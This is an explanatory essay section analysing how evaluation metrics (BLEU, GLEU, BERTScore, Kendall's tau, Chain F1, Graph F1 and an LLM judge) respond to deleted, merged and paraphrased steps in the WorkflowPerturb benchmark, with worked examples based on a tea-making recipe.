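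The same correction reverses the pattern for BLEU. The published slopes fall from 1.33 to 1.14, but the corrected slopes rise from about 1.24 to about 1.35. The step counts are rounded, so the data alone cannot establish this rise, but BLEU's formula predicts it because the brevity penalty becomes steeper as more text is deleted, until half is gone. A team that read BLEU as a percentage of completeness would overestimate the loss, especially in heavily damaged workflows. At the most severe level, for example, 46% of the steps remain but BLEU is 0.29.

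### Merging and paraphrase

Kanda and colleagues' program joins all the steps of a workflow into one continuous text before scoring. This removes the boundaries between steps, so a merge that only put two steps on one line would score 1.00 on both metrics. Any drop in score after merging must therefore come from changes in the wording.

Adding the word "and" is one such change, but it is too small to explain the results. Joining one, two and three pairs of tea steps with "and" gives BLEU scores of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75, whereas the benchmark's averages are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.51. GPT-4o evidently rewrote or shortened the steps as it combined them. An earlier version of the paper includes an instruction for the model to describe the combined actions concisely. Even light condensing lowers the score noticeably. If the first two tea steps become "fill the kettle and boil it for two minutes", the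 text loses only "with water", which any reader would supply, but BLEU drops from 0.91 to 0.88.

This makes BLEU's agreement with the target scores misleading. Its averages for merges are within 0.03 of the targets of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, but those targets penalize the loss of step boundaries, which BLEU as Kanda and colleagues computed it cannot detect. The agreement depends on how freely GPT-4o rewrote the text when it merged steps. A model that merged steps without condensing them would do the same structural damage and get a much higher score.

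The paraphrase results support this explanation. Paraphrasing changes only the wording, yet it lowers the scores at the same rate as merging. The average sensitivity per unit of nominal rate under both is 0.88 for BLEU and 0.84 for GLEU. At the 50% level, BLEU is 0.50 below the paraphrase target of 1.00. The single reworded tea step scored 0.77, below the benchmark's 0.85 for its mildest paraphrases, because the tea paraphrase replaced all five words, while GPT-4o's rewording presumably kept some of the original vocabulary.

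In Kanda and colleagues' tables, both overlap metrics fall more under deletion than under merging at all three levels, although they write the opposite at one point. Their sensitivity analysis agrees with the tables, with BLEU at 1.23 for deletion and 0.88 for merging. This is also what we would expect from how the metrics are calculated, because a deletion removes whole steps and incurs the full brevity penalty, while a merge leaves most of the words in place.

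Deletion lowers the scores most, but not by enough to identify the cause of a particular score. A workflow with a BLEU score of 0.68 would be within one standard deviation of the average for 10% deletions (target score 0.90), 30% merges (0.70), 50% merges (0.50) and 30% paraphrases (1.00).

Kanda and colleagues decided against BLEU as the main alarm for missing steps because it responds to all three perturbations. They recommend it instead for detecting changes of wording, with an alarm whenever the score falls below 0.70. This alarm goes off for 58.8% of the 30% paraphrases and 91.8% of the 50% paraphrases, but it also goes off for 92.2% of the 30% deletions, so it does not single out changes of wording. It could still be useful to a team that wants to know when a new version of its software has started to phrase things differently, for whatever reason. A team that used it to detect incomplete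 workflows would mostly learn to ignore it, because every alarm set off by a paraphrase would be false.

### Restoring the length with filler

If length is responsible for most of BLEU's fall, adding filler should recover some of the lost score. Suppose someone deletes step 4 of the tea instructions and adds "enjoy your cup of tea" at the end. The text has 30 words again, so the brevity penalty disappears, but the five new words match nothing, and the precisions fall to 25/30, 23/29, 21/28 and 19/27. These two effects almost cancel out, so BLEU rises only from 0.763 to 0.769.

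The gain from removing the length penalty and the loss of precision don't cancel out when more is missing. Without its last three steps, the text has 15 words and perfect precision, so its BLEU score equals the penalty, exp(−1) = 0.37. Adding 15 words of irrelevant filler removes the penalty and roughly halves each precision, which raises BLEU to 0.47, although the instructions are no more complete and considerably worse to read. Repeating the surviving steps would not score higher than adding filler, because clipping gives credit for each sequence only as often as it occurs in the reference.

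GLEU is 0.47 both with and without the 15 filler words. As long as the candidate is no longer than the reference, GLEU depends only on how many of the reference's word sequences appear in the candidate, so padding doesn't change the score. This makes GLEU the better of the two metrics for this purpose, at least when there is a single reference and the reasons for avoiding recall do not apply. However, Yari and colleagues found that across six Indian languages, GLEU agreed with human ratings slightly less well than BLEU did, and both agreed only weakly.

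WorkflowPerturb deletes steps without adding filler, so every missing step also shortens the text. A language model that leaves out a step won't necessarily produce a shorter answer, and may well explain another step at greater length. BLEU would not respond to such an omission as strongly as it does to deletions in the benchmark, because the brevity penalty behind that response would not apply. It would respond only to the unfamiliar wording, and it responds to that in the same way whether the cause is a harmless rewording or a real omission. For example, the tea text with step 4 missing and the five filler words added has the same four precisions as the text with step 5 reworded, and so the same BLEU and GLEU scores.

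## BERTScore and the matching of meanings

BLEU and GLEU give the reworded tea instructions almost the same score as the version with a step missing, because they credit only identical words. BERTScore was an attempt to credit similar meanings too. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) showed why this was needed in *BERTScore*, using the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

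BERTScore's response to missing steps depends heavily on how the evaluator combines precision with recall and which pieces of text they compare, though these choices have little to do with meaning.

### From words to a score

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A pretrained language model then converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings are contextual, meaning they depend on the surrounding words, so "boil" gets one embedding in a recipe and another in a description of a skin infection. BERTScore compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1.

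Next, BERTScore matches every token with the most similar token in the other text. The matching is greedy, meaning that each token takes its best match regardless of what the other tokens have taken, so several tokens can share a partner. If the reference has K tokens with embeddings r₁ to r_K, and the candidate has L tokens with embeddings c₁ to c_L, then

Recall = (1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ),

Precision = (1/L) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ),

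F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall).

Recall averages over the reference's tokens, so it measures how well the candidate covers the reference. Precision averages over the candidate's tokens, so it measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. An optional weighting counts rare words more heavily, so that losing "kettle" lowers the score more than losing "the". Rarity is only a rough guide to importance, though, since "not" is one of the most common words in English and removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

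In theory the scores run from −1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated sentences score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They made a million pairs of random sentences, took the average score of the pairs as a baseline b, and converted each score s to

(s − b) / (1 − b).

After rescaling, unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text still scores 1. In an example from *bert score*, the software's page on the Python package index PyPI, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Rescaling never changes how texts rank, but with that baseline it makes differences between scores about six times as large. A BERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing whether it has been rescaled.

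### Why F1 hides about half of a deletion

Suppose someone deletes step 4 of the tea instructions and scores the whole text at once. Every remaining word still has a counterpart in the reference, so precision stays close to 1. Recall falls because the five words of "pour contents over this slowly" can now be matched only to words in other steps.

A rough calculation of the effect assumes that the surviving words match perfectly, the missing words match no better than random text, and the baseline is 0.83. Deleting one, two or three steps then lowers rescaled recall to 0.83, 0.67 or 0.50, which equals the share of the text that remains. Rescaled F1 falls only to 0.92, 0.83 or 0.74. F1 falls about half as much as recall because precision does not change, and the unrescaled precision and recall are so close that F1 is nearly their arithmetic mean.

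The real loss may be smaller still, because words from a missing step usually match the rest of the same procedure better than they would match random text. "Pour", for instance, can pair with "fill". When the steps of a procedure share most of their vocabulary, greedy matching could leave the score almost unchanged after an omission. A deletion should also lower precision a little, though, because it changes the context of the words next to the gap and so alters their embeddings.

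Merging steps should barely change the BERTScore. Joining steps 1 and 2 with "and" leaves recall near 1 and adds one unmatched word to the candidate, which gives a rescaled F1 of 0.98 under the same assumptions.

### The truncation tests of 2022

Tianxing He and colleagues tested BERTScore on summaries of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article, they cut growing amounts from the end of one human-written summary and compared what remained with ten others. Recall fell as expected, but precision rose enough to offset the fall, so F1 did not decrease.

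They conjecture that this happens because summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning. This makes sense for news, where most writers open with the main event and then choose different details. Cutting the end of a summary would then remove the words with the weakest matches and raise the average match among the rest. The tea calculation doesn't show this effect because it starts from a perfect copy, whose precision cannot rise.

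BERTScore passed the same test on German–English translations. The two human versions mostly differed by only a few words, so the end of the text matched as well as the beginning, and cutting it did not raise precision. Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, got a similar result by comparing news articles with damaged copies of themselves. BERTScore fell continuously to nearly zero as they dropped more words at random. The failure on summaries therefore depends on how the candidate relates to the reference, and a test that damages copies of the reference, as WorkflowPerturb does, is unlikely to reveal it.

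ROUGE, a family of word-overlap metrics that He and colleagues likewise computed as F-measures, also failed the truncation test on summaries, so BERTScore's failure cannot be blamed on its embeddings. Embeddings have a different weakness, which appeared when Koch and colleagues negated sentences. BERTScore still averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, even though negation reverses what a sentence says. BLEU, which was not designed to measure meaning, did no better.

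He and colleagues advise users to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight in the combined score. The standard formula for doing so is

F_β = (1 + β²) × Precision × Recall / (β² × Precision + Recall),

where a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 2, the tea instructions without step 4 would score 0.87 instead of 0.92, closer to the 0.83 of the text that remains.

Recall should not be used alone, because a candidate can raise its recall by including everything. When He and colleagues submitted the entire news article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, but precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which lowered F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. The equivalent for a workflow would be listing every action anyone might need. The starting F1 of 0.223, for an intact human-written summary, is also far below the scores of WorkflowPerturb's workflows with half their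 steps missing.

### A score that rises as more steps disappear

Kanda and colleagues report the following averages for rescaled F1 on WorkflowPerturb.

| | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Merging | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Two of these rows contradict the predictions above. Under deletion, BERTScore rises between the 30% and 50% levels, even though more steps are missing. Merging should barely affect BERTScore, but even the mildest edits lower it to 0.41. The other six metrics in the study all give mild merging at least 0.65.

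The first anomaly arises from how Kanda and colleagues applied the metric. They scored the workflow as one text for BLEU and GLEU, but for BERTScore their program compares the first step of the candidate with the first step of the reference, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter list runs out. It discards the surplus steps and averages the scores of the pairs. A missing step therefore lowers the score only by misaligning later steps.

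Deleting more steps also shortens the list of pairs, which averages 5.5, 4.1 and 3.0 pairs at the three deletion levels. The remaining pairs come from the start of the workflow, where fewer deletions have shifted the steps. Kanda and colleagues attribute the rise to this shrinking set of early pairs. At the 50% level, workflows with one or two pairs average 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those with six or more.

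### What an early merge does to the pairs

The same rule probably explains the merging scores. If someone joins steps 1 and 2 of the tea instructions, the program makes these comparisons:

| Reference | Merged candidate |
|---|---|
| fill the kettle with water | fill the kettle with water and boil it for two minutes |
| boil it for two minutes | put one teabag in mug |
| put one teabag in mug | pour contents over this slowly |
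| pour contents over this slowly | wait until colour turns dark |
| wait until colour turns dark | remove bag then add milk |
| remove bag then add milk | (no comparison) |

The candidate contains every instruction in the right order, but only the first pair of steps has anything in common. To see how much the position of an edit matters, suppose for illustration that identical steps score 1.00, mismatched steps 0.30, and a merged step 0.70 against its first half. The next table compares the resulting averages with the whole-text F1 calculated earlier.

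| Edit | Identical pairs | Step-by-step score | Whole-text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 deleted | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Step 4 deleted | 3 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Step 1 deleted | 0 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Steps 5 and 6 merged | 4 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Steps 1 and 2 merged | 0 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

With step-by-step pairing, a workflow missing its last step gets a perfect score, while an edited workflow with all its content intact gets 0.38. The score depends far more on where the edit was made than on whether it removed content.

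Misalignment probably explains the low merging scores better than the interpretation of Kanda and colleagues, who take them as a sign that embedding similarity is sensitive to abstraction, meaning the replacement of detailed steps with broader ones. At the 10% level, nearly every workflow contains just one merged step, among an average of about 5.5. If all the other steps had stayed aligned and unchanged, the average score would be about 0.82 even if the merged step scored zero. The actual average is 0.41, so most of the other pairs must have scored poorly too, as they would if the steps were misaligned.

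GPT-4o also probably tended to merge early steps and delete late ones. If it had deleted one step at random, half of the remaining pairs would still line up on average, and mismatched pairs would have to score 0.62 to produce the observed 0.81. They presumably score much less, since mild merging averages 0.41 over all its pairs, so the deletions must have come late enough to leave most pairs intact. For merges, the illustrative values average 0.66 if every pair of neighbouring tea steps is equally likely to be joined, but 0.38 if the merge always comes first. The observed score is much closer to the second figure. The worked examples in GPT-4o's instructions fit this pattern, since the deletion example drops the last step and the merging example begins by joining the first two.

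All of this is inferred from averages rather than measured. The benchmark is public, so anyone could test the inference by recording where each edit falls and rescoring the texts with a different pairing. Until someone does, the merging row is poor evidence that BERTScore detects a loss of meaning.

The paraphrase row gives the clearest view of the metric itself, because rewording leaves the number of steps unchanged and every pair lines up. Dividing each drop in score by the actual share of reworded steps (about 15%, 37% and 54%) gives about 0.39 in each case, so a reworded step scores roughly 0.61 on average. A mismatched step appears to score much lower, but 0.39 is still a substantial penalty for an edit that is supposed to preserve the meaning.

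The published slopes for BERTScore are 0.24 for deletion, 0.23 for merging and 0.39 for paraphrase. Each slope covers only the range from 10% to 50%, so it excludes any loss before the 10% level. Under merging, BERTScore has already lost 0.59 by that level. The slopes therefore don't show that the metric is most sensitive to paraphrase, the one harmless edit.

### The case for pairing, and an alternative

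Kanda and colleagues chose the pairing rule so that BERTScore would measure meaning separately from their other metrics. They did not want it to penalize missing steps, which other metrics in their set already count. They also decided against finding the best partner for each step, because their structural metrics already do this. They argue that the first part of a damaged workflow is a faithful sample for measuring meaning because the surviving steps keep their order.

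Avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim, but the rule doesn't achieve it. The rule compares steps by position, and when some are missing, the surviving steps keep their order but not their positions. Missing steps still lower the score, but the amount now depends on where they were, so the score doesn't measure completeness and isn't a clean measure of meaning either.

This matters less for detecting missing steps, because Kanda and colleagues don't include BERTScore in the check they recommend for those. They do recommend it, alongside BLEU and GLEU, to help establish whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. A workflow that merges two early steps could easily fail this second check even if its meaning hasn't changed.

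The simplest alternative is to join the steps and score the whole text at once. Zhang and colleagues define BERTScore for one reference text and one candidate text, so the metric doesn't require numbered pairs. Its greedy matching would still match the words of a displaced step wherever they had moved. Reporting recall separately would give a direct but lenient measure of missing content.

With the usual models, the BERTScore software cuts off anything beyond 510 tokens, according to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. A six-step workflow fits if its steps average no more than 85 tokens, but a long industrial procedure might not. Its final steps would then be left out of the comparison, and nobody could tell from the score whether they were missing from the text being scored.

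### Fluent text with the facts gone

Filler can restore part of a lost BLEU score, and it is a problem for BERTScore too, especially when it sounds plausible. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) studied an extreme case. They deleted characters or words from BBC news articles, had a language model reconstruct the originals from the remaining text, and used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with its source.

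Four annotators then checked 54 of the reconstructions without knowing how much text had been deleted, and marked each fact as preserved, distorted or missing. When half of the text remained, about half of the facts were preserved. When 10% of the text remained, only 3% of the facts were preserved, but the reconstructions still had a BERTScore of about 0.84. The score was still high because the language model had produced fluent news prose that resembled other news prose.

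Part of the problem is the scale. These scores appear to be unrescaled, and Zou and colleagues observe that text of the right genre scores above 0.8 regardless of its content. If the baseline for their model were also 0.83, a score of 0.84 would become about 0.06 after rescaling, which is clearly poor. Across the 54 texts, BERTScore still correlated with the share of facts preserved, at 0.776, so it can distinguish light damage from heavy damage.

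Rescaling would not help with the choice between methods, because it leaves their order unchanged, and a method with a higher BERTScore can preserve fewer of the names. One deletion method was designed to maximize an estimate of BERTScore. With half of the text kept, it scored 0.948, the highest of the three word-level methods, but its reconstructions contained only 65% of the original mentions of people, places and other named entities. A simpler method based on word frequency scored 0.931 and preserved 72%.

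Compression can also produce the opposite mismatch, in which a text departs from its reference but is still right. In *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), eight language models answered questions in a telegraphic style, without words such as articles and prepositions. The study compared each answer with the same model's normal answer, using a model that judges whether each text implies the other. For the six models not classed as reasoning models, 51.9% of the telegraphic outputs were correct but no longer matched the normal version. That test did not rely on BERTScore, but the same difficulty applies to any metric that treats one text as the standard, because a short answer can omit much of a long reference and still include everything the question required.

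## Kendall's tau and step matching: scoring order and structure

Kendall's tau, Chain F1 and Graph F1 compare whole steps, whereas BLEU, GLEU and BERTScore compare words. A program first matches the candidate's steps to the reference's, then scores the order of the matched steps or the arrows between them. This should suit workflows better, and Kanda and colleagues recommend the three metrics as the main checks for missing and merged steps. But the usual formula for tau doesn't respond to deletion, and the two F1 scores depend heavily on the matching, which a change of wording can disrupt.

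### How tau measures order

Take any two steps that appear in both texts. They form a concordant pair if they come in the same order in both, and a discordant pair if the order is reversed. With n matched steps there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant and D discordant, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The six tea steps make 15 pairs. If someone puts "wait until colour turns dark" before "pour contents over this slowly", one pair is discordant and tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Swapping the first and last steps makes nine pairs discordant, so tau falls to −0.20.

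Decent evidence suggests that tau captures something readers care about. In *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, Lapata (2006) rearranged eight texts of eight sentences each into 64 versions and asked 179 people how comprehensible they were. Tau's correlation with the average ratings was 0.45, not far below the 0.56 correlation between individual raters and the rest of the group. In a second experiment, 32 people read texts with a high tau faster, averaging 5.8 seconds per sentence compared with 7.3 seconds for texts with a low tau. But Lapata proposed tau for arranging items that someone has already selected, and every version of a text contained the same eight sentences, so these results support tau as a measure of order and have no bearing on omissions.

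Tau suits the task of reordering shuffled steps for the same reason. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, gave five language models 1,700 recipes, each with six to eight steps in random order, and asked for the original order. After three worked examples, Llama 3.1 put only 45% of the steps in the correct position, yet its average tau was 0.83. In the tea instructions, moving only the last step to the front puts every step in the wrong position but reverses just five of the 15 pairs, so tau is 0.33. A third measure, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in the same order in both lists, whether or not they are adjacent. In this example it is five out of six, or 0.83.

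Even on this task, tau has a drawback because it counts every pair equally. Anika and Miah used a language model to filter out recipes with interchangeable steps, such as chopping onions and chopping potatoes, which reduced 5,000 recipes to 1,740. Their printed example still ends with the line "serves 4-6", which isn't an action. Swapping that line with the baking step before it would lower tau by 0.13, as much as a swap that puts waiting for the tea to darken before pouring in the water.

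### Tau when steps go missing

In its plain form, tau is insensitive to both deletion and merging. Deleting step 4 of the tea instructions leaves five steps, which make ten pairs, all concordant, so tau is 10/10 = 1. Deleting two more leaves three pairs, also concordant, so tau is still 1. Instructions that stop once the kettle has boiled also score 1, though tau is undefined when only one step is left because there are no pairs. A merged step may match one of its originals or neither, but the matched steps stay in order, so merging doesn't lower tau.

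The averages that Kanda and colleagues report are very different.

| | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau from the formula, after a clean deletion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reported tau after deletion | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Share of steps left after deletion | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Reported tau after merging | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Reported tau after paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

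Their paper prints the formula above and defines n as the number of aligned steps, so that formula cannot have produced these deletion scores. The steps that remain after deletion are still in order, which contradicts the explanation in an earlier version of the paper that the scores fall because losing intermediate steps disrupts the order. Disorder is an even less plausible explanation for the merging score, because a tau of 0.17 would mean that the matched steps come in an almost random order, and GPT-4o only joined neighbouring steps.

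The deletion scores are all within 0.04 of the share of steps left. The most likely explanation is that the program also penalizes steps that have no match in the other text, for example by multiplying tau by the share of reference steps that have a match. The paper mentions no such penalty, so this is an inference from average scores.

The scoring code would settle the matter, and the score of a single six-step workflow with one step cleanly deleted would almost settle it. The printed formula gives that workflow 1.00, while multiplying by the share of matched steps gives 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing by all 15 pairs in the reference, instead of the ten that remain, would give 0.67, but the published scores already rule this version out because it would average roughly 0.69, 0.36 and 0.17 over the whole benchmark after deletion.

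Adding a penalty to tau is acceptable. RIBES, the translation metric that Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010) built on rank correlation of word order, multiplies tau by further terms, and NLTK documents the calculation. However, readers can't reproduce the score in WorkflowPerturb. Kanda and colleagues recommend tau as the main check for merged steps, but a team that computed it from the printed formula would get about 1 for nearly every merge.

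### Matching steps and scoring the chain

Chain F1 and Graph F1 come from *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced WorFBench. Both metrics begin by matching steps, which Kanda and colleagues do in three stages. They first use Sentence-BERT to convert each step into a single embedding. They then find the one-to-one assignment of candidate steps to reference steps with the highest total similarity, and discard every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.8. Unlike their step-by-step BERTScore, this method can match a step even if an earlier deletion has shifted its position.

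Chain F1 then goes through the matched candidate steps in order and lists the positions of their partners in the reference. The longest increasing subsequence of that list, of length l, is the largest set of matched steps in the right order. If the candidate has p steps and the reference has n, precision is l/p and recall is l/n, so

Chain F1 = 2l / (p + n).

Some steps in a branching workflow can come in more than one valid order. Qiao and colleagues compare the candidate with up to 20 such orders and take the best result, whereas Kanda and colleagues use only the order in which the reference lists its steps. This choice makes no difference for simple chains, which make up most of the benchmark.

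Without step 4, the tea instructions match positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so l = 5 and Chain F1 = 10/11 = 0.91. More generally, if a share q of the steps remains and all of them match, precision is 1 and recall is q, which gives

F1 = 2q / (1 + q).

The next table compares this prediction with the reported averages.

| | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted F1 after deletion | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
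| Chain F1 after deletion | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Graph F1 after deletion | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Chain F1 after merging | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Graph F1 after merging | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Chain F1 after paraphrase | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Graph F1 after paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The predictions for deletion are only 0.01 or 0.02 too high. Part of the difference comes from calculating q from average step counts, which understates the share of steps that short workflows lose.

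As steps are deleted, F1 at first falls half as fast as the share of steps left, then faster as more disappear. An earlier version of the paper describes this fall as nearly linear, and the published slopes, 0.71 and 0.74, are consistent with that. But those slopes use the nominal deletion rates, and the actual rates give about 0.66 and 0.88. The uneven spacing of the three deletion levels happened to make the curve look straight. The slow initial fall matters most for long procedures, where deleting one step in 20 still leaves an F1 of 0.97, however important the step was.

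Solving the formula for q gives F1/(2 − F1), which converts the measured Chain F1 scores into shares of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.44. The reported values of tau after deletion are 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44. These shares match tau more closely than the step counts did, which makes it considerably more likely that tau penalizes unmatched steps.

Chain F1 penalises a misplaced step more than a missing one, because a misplaced step lowers both precision and recall, while a missing step lowers only recall. If "wait until colour turns dark" comes before "pour contents over this slowly", all six steps match but only five are in order, so the score is 10/12 = 0.83. Leaving out the pouring step scores 0.91. This seems backwards for tea, because someone following the swapped version still pours the water.

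### Why merging costs more than deletion

When someone joins steps 1 and 2 of the tea instructions, the one-to-one rule allows the joined step to match only one of the originals. If its similarity to either original is at least 0.8, five steps match and the score is 0.91, the same as if one step had been deleted. Otherwise, only four steps match and the score is 8/11 = 0.73, as if the candidate lacked two steps and contained one that doesn't belong.

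The difference between the two outcomes grows with the number of merges.

| Merge of the six tea steps | Steps left | Every joined step matches an original | No joined step matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 5 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Three pairs | 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Four steps in one block | 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

At the mildest level of merging, Chain F1 would average about 0.92 if every joined step matched an original step and 0.75 if none did. The reported 0.86 suggests that roughly two-thirds of the joined steps matched. Heavier merging produces more joined steps, or longer ones, and a long joined step is probably less similar to any one original step. This would explain why Graph F1 falls to 0.45 after merging but only to 0.61 after deletion.

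Failed matches explain the steeper fall better than disrupted arrows and paths do, because Chain F1 ignores arrows and falls just as far. An earlier version of the paper attributes the fall to the arrows and paths. If failed matches are the cause, the size of the penalty depends on wording. For the same structural change, the tea instructions' score falls by 0.09 when the joined step has a similarity of 0.81 to one of its originals, and by 0.27 when the similarity is 0.79.

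### Paraphrases that fail to match

Rewording leaves a workflow's structure intact, so a structural score should stay at 1. Kanda and colleagues found that Graph F1 fell below 1 for 19.6% of workflows with 10% paraphrasing, 42.5% with 30%, and 59.2% with 50%. They attribute most of these drops to the step matching, not to changes in structure. At 10%, nearly every workflow has only one reworded step, so about one in five reworded steps seems to have failed to match its original.

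When a reworded step fails to match, F1 falls further than if the step had been deleted, because the step counts as both missing and surplus. For example, if "let tea steep till brown" doesn't match "wait until colour turns dark", five of the six steps in each text match and both F1 scores are 0.83, compared with 0.91 for deleting a step. Average scores are still much higher under paraphrase than under deletion, but only because most reworded steps do match.

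The cut-off of 0.8 is partly responsible. Qiao and colleagues used 0.6 with the same embedding model. Kanda and colleagues chose 0.8 because they regard steps with lower similarity as only loosely related, and they acknowledge that they did not test a range of values. A lower cut-off would match many more paraphrases, but it would also let more joined steps match one of their originals, which would make merging look more like deletion. In a real model's output, where steps are not copies of the reference, it could also match an irrelevant step to a reference step that the output omits.

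The two studies also apply the cut-off at different points. Qiao and colleagues set low similarities to zero before looking for the best assignment, while Kanda and colleagues find the assignment first and then discard weak pairs. The second order can lose a good match. Suppose candidate step A has a similarity of 0.82 to reference step 1 and 0.79 to step 2, while candidate step B has 0.70 and 0.10. The assignment with the highest total pairs A with step 2 and B with step 1, for a sum of 1.49 against 0.92. Both pairs are below the 0.8 cut-off, so the program discards them and leaves A unmatched. Applying the cut-off first would have matched A with step 1. This problem is probably uncommon, because it requires an unusual combination of similarities.

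The failed matches also complicate the explanation for tau. Suppose the program penalizes tau by subtracting the number of unmatched steps in both texts, divided by the number of steps in the reference. If the number of matches is estimated from Chain F1, this rule gives 0.82, 0.61 and 0.43 for deletion and 0.74, 0.45 and 0.18 for merging. All six values are within about 0.01 of the reported ones, which is probably not a coincidence. But the same rule would give paraphrases roughly 0.92, 0.82 and 0.70, and their reported tau never falls below 0.99. If there is a penalty of this kind, the program must match reworded steps differently for tau than for Chain F1, and averages alone can't show whether it does.

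When steps are calls to software tools, an evaluator can compare them without embeddings. *FlowScout* (2026) scores a workflow by the longest common subsequence between the tool calls it produces and those in the reference, and two calls match only if the tool's name and arguments are identical. Rewording a step doesn't change this score as long as it leads to the same call. Merging two steps doesn't change it either if the software still makes both calls, so the score would distinguish merges that lose an action from merges that only move a boundary between steps. The method doesn't work for the WikiHow workflows, whose steps are instructions to people.

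### Graph F1 and the arrows

Graph F1 uses the same formula as Chain F1 but replaces l with k, the number of steps in the largest set that has the same arrows in both workflows. These steps and arrows form the maximum common induced subgraph. Finding it exactly can take far too long for large graphs, so Kanda and colleagues approximate it by starting with all the matched steps and repeatedly removing any whose neighbours differ between the two workflows, until every remaining step has the same neighbours in both.

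By this rule, a deletion from the middle of a workflow should lower Graph F1 more than Chain F1. Without step 4, the tea instructions go straight from step 3 to step 5. If the damaged copy has an arrow between those two steps, each has a neighbour that it lacks in the reference. Removing one of them leaves four steps that agree with the reference, and the score is 8/11 = 0.73. If the program removes both, three steps remain and the score is 0.55. Chain F1 for the same text is 0.91. Yet the reported averages for the two metrics after deletion are equal at all three levels.

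The BLEU scores suggest that GPT-4o deleted many steps from the middle of workflows, not only from the ends, where no new arrow is needed. Perhaps the damaged copies have no arrow across the gap. Graph F1 for the tea would then also be 0.91, although the workflow would be in two pieces with no arrow to show which comes first. Or the program may differ from its description. Anyone with the benchmark's files could find out by checking the arrows in a few damaged workflows.

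The two metrics differ considerably on workflows written by models. Qiao and colleagues evaluated 18 models and found Graph F1 well below Chain F1 for all of them. GPT-4, for example, averaged 0.67 on Chain F1 and 0.52 on Graph F1. Some of its low-scoring workflows had the right steps but the wrong dependencies between them, a fault that none of the perturbations in WorkflowPerturb deliberately introduces. A team that chose its metrics from the WorkflowPerturb averages alone could reasonably conclude that Graph F1 adds nothing to Chain F1 and drop it, leaving no check on the dependencies between steps.

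## Judges that see the reference

A reference-based judge is a language model that grades the candidate with the reference in its prompt. It has no similarity cut-off, unlike Chain F1 and Graph F1, which miss some reworded steps because of theirs. For example, "Let tea steep till brown" and "wait until colour turns dark" have no words in common, but a capable model should recognize that they describe the same step.

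Having the reference also makes judges agree more with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement was 0.77 with the reference answer in the prompt and 0.47 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges that agree can still all make the same mistake, but a judge without a reference answer has to infer what a complete answer would contain, and Fox and colleagues found that such judges largely miss omissions.

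### The judge in WorkflowPerturb

Kanda and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge. Its prompt contains the task, both workflows, a rubric and five brief examples of graded cases. It instructs the model to work in this order:

1. List the steps and arrows of both workflows.
2. Match the steps by content.
3. Identify any missing, extra or reordered steps.
4. Choose a grade from 0 to 5.
5. Check that the grade follows the rubric, and change it if it doesn't.

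The model returns its reasoning, the first and final grades, and a one-sentence justification. Kanda and colleagues made three separate calls for each workflow, averaged the grades and divided by 5 to get a score between 0 and 1.

| Grade | Score | Condition in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | Perfect match |
| 4 | 0.80 | Only one minor step missing |
| 3 | 0.60 | Minor reordering, or one non-critical step extra or missing |
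| 2 | 0.40 | Several key steps missing, or wrong steps added |
| 1 | 0.20 | Major flaws that break the core logic |
| 0 | 0.00 | Completely incorrect or irrelevant |

Grades 4 and 3 overlap, because it is hard to say how a "minor" step differs from a "non-critical" one. The rubric has no specific grade for a single missing critical step. The tea instructions would get a 4 or a 3 without the milk step, but could reasonably get a 1 without the pouring step. The rubric therefore lets the judge treat some steps as more important than others, while the benchmark's target scores do not distinguish steps by importance.

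The rubric is much less precise about larger losses. It has no grade for exactly two missing steps, and it doesn't distinguish between three and four. None of the five examples shows merged steps or more than one missing step.

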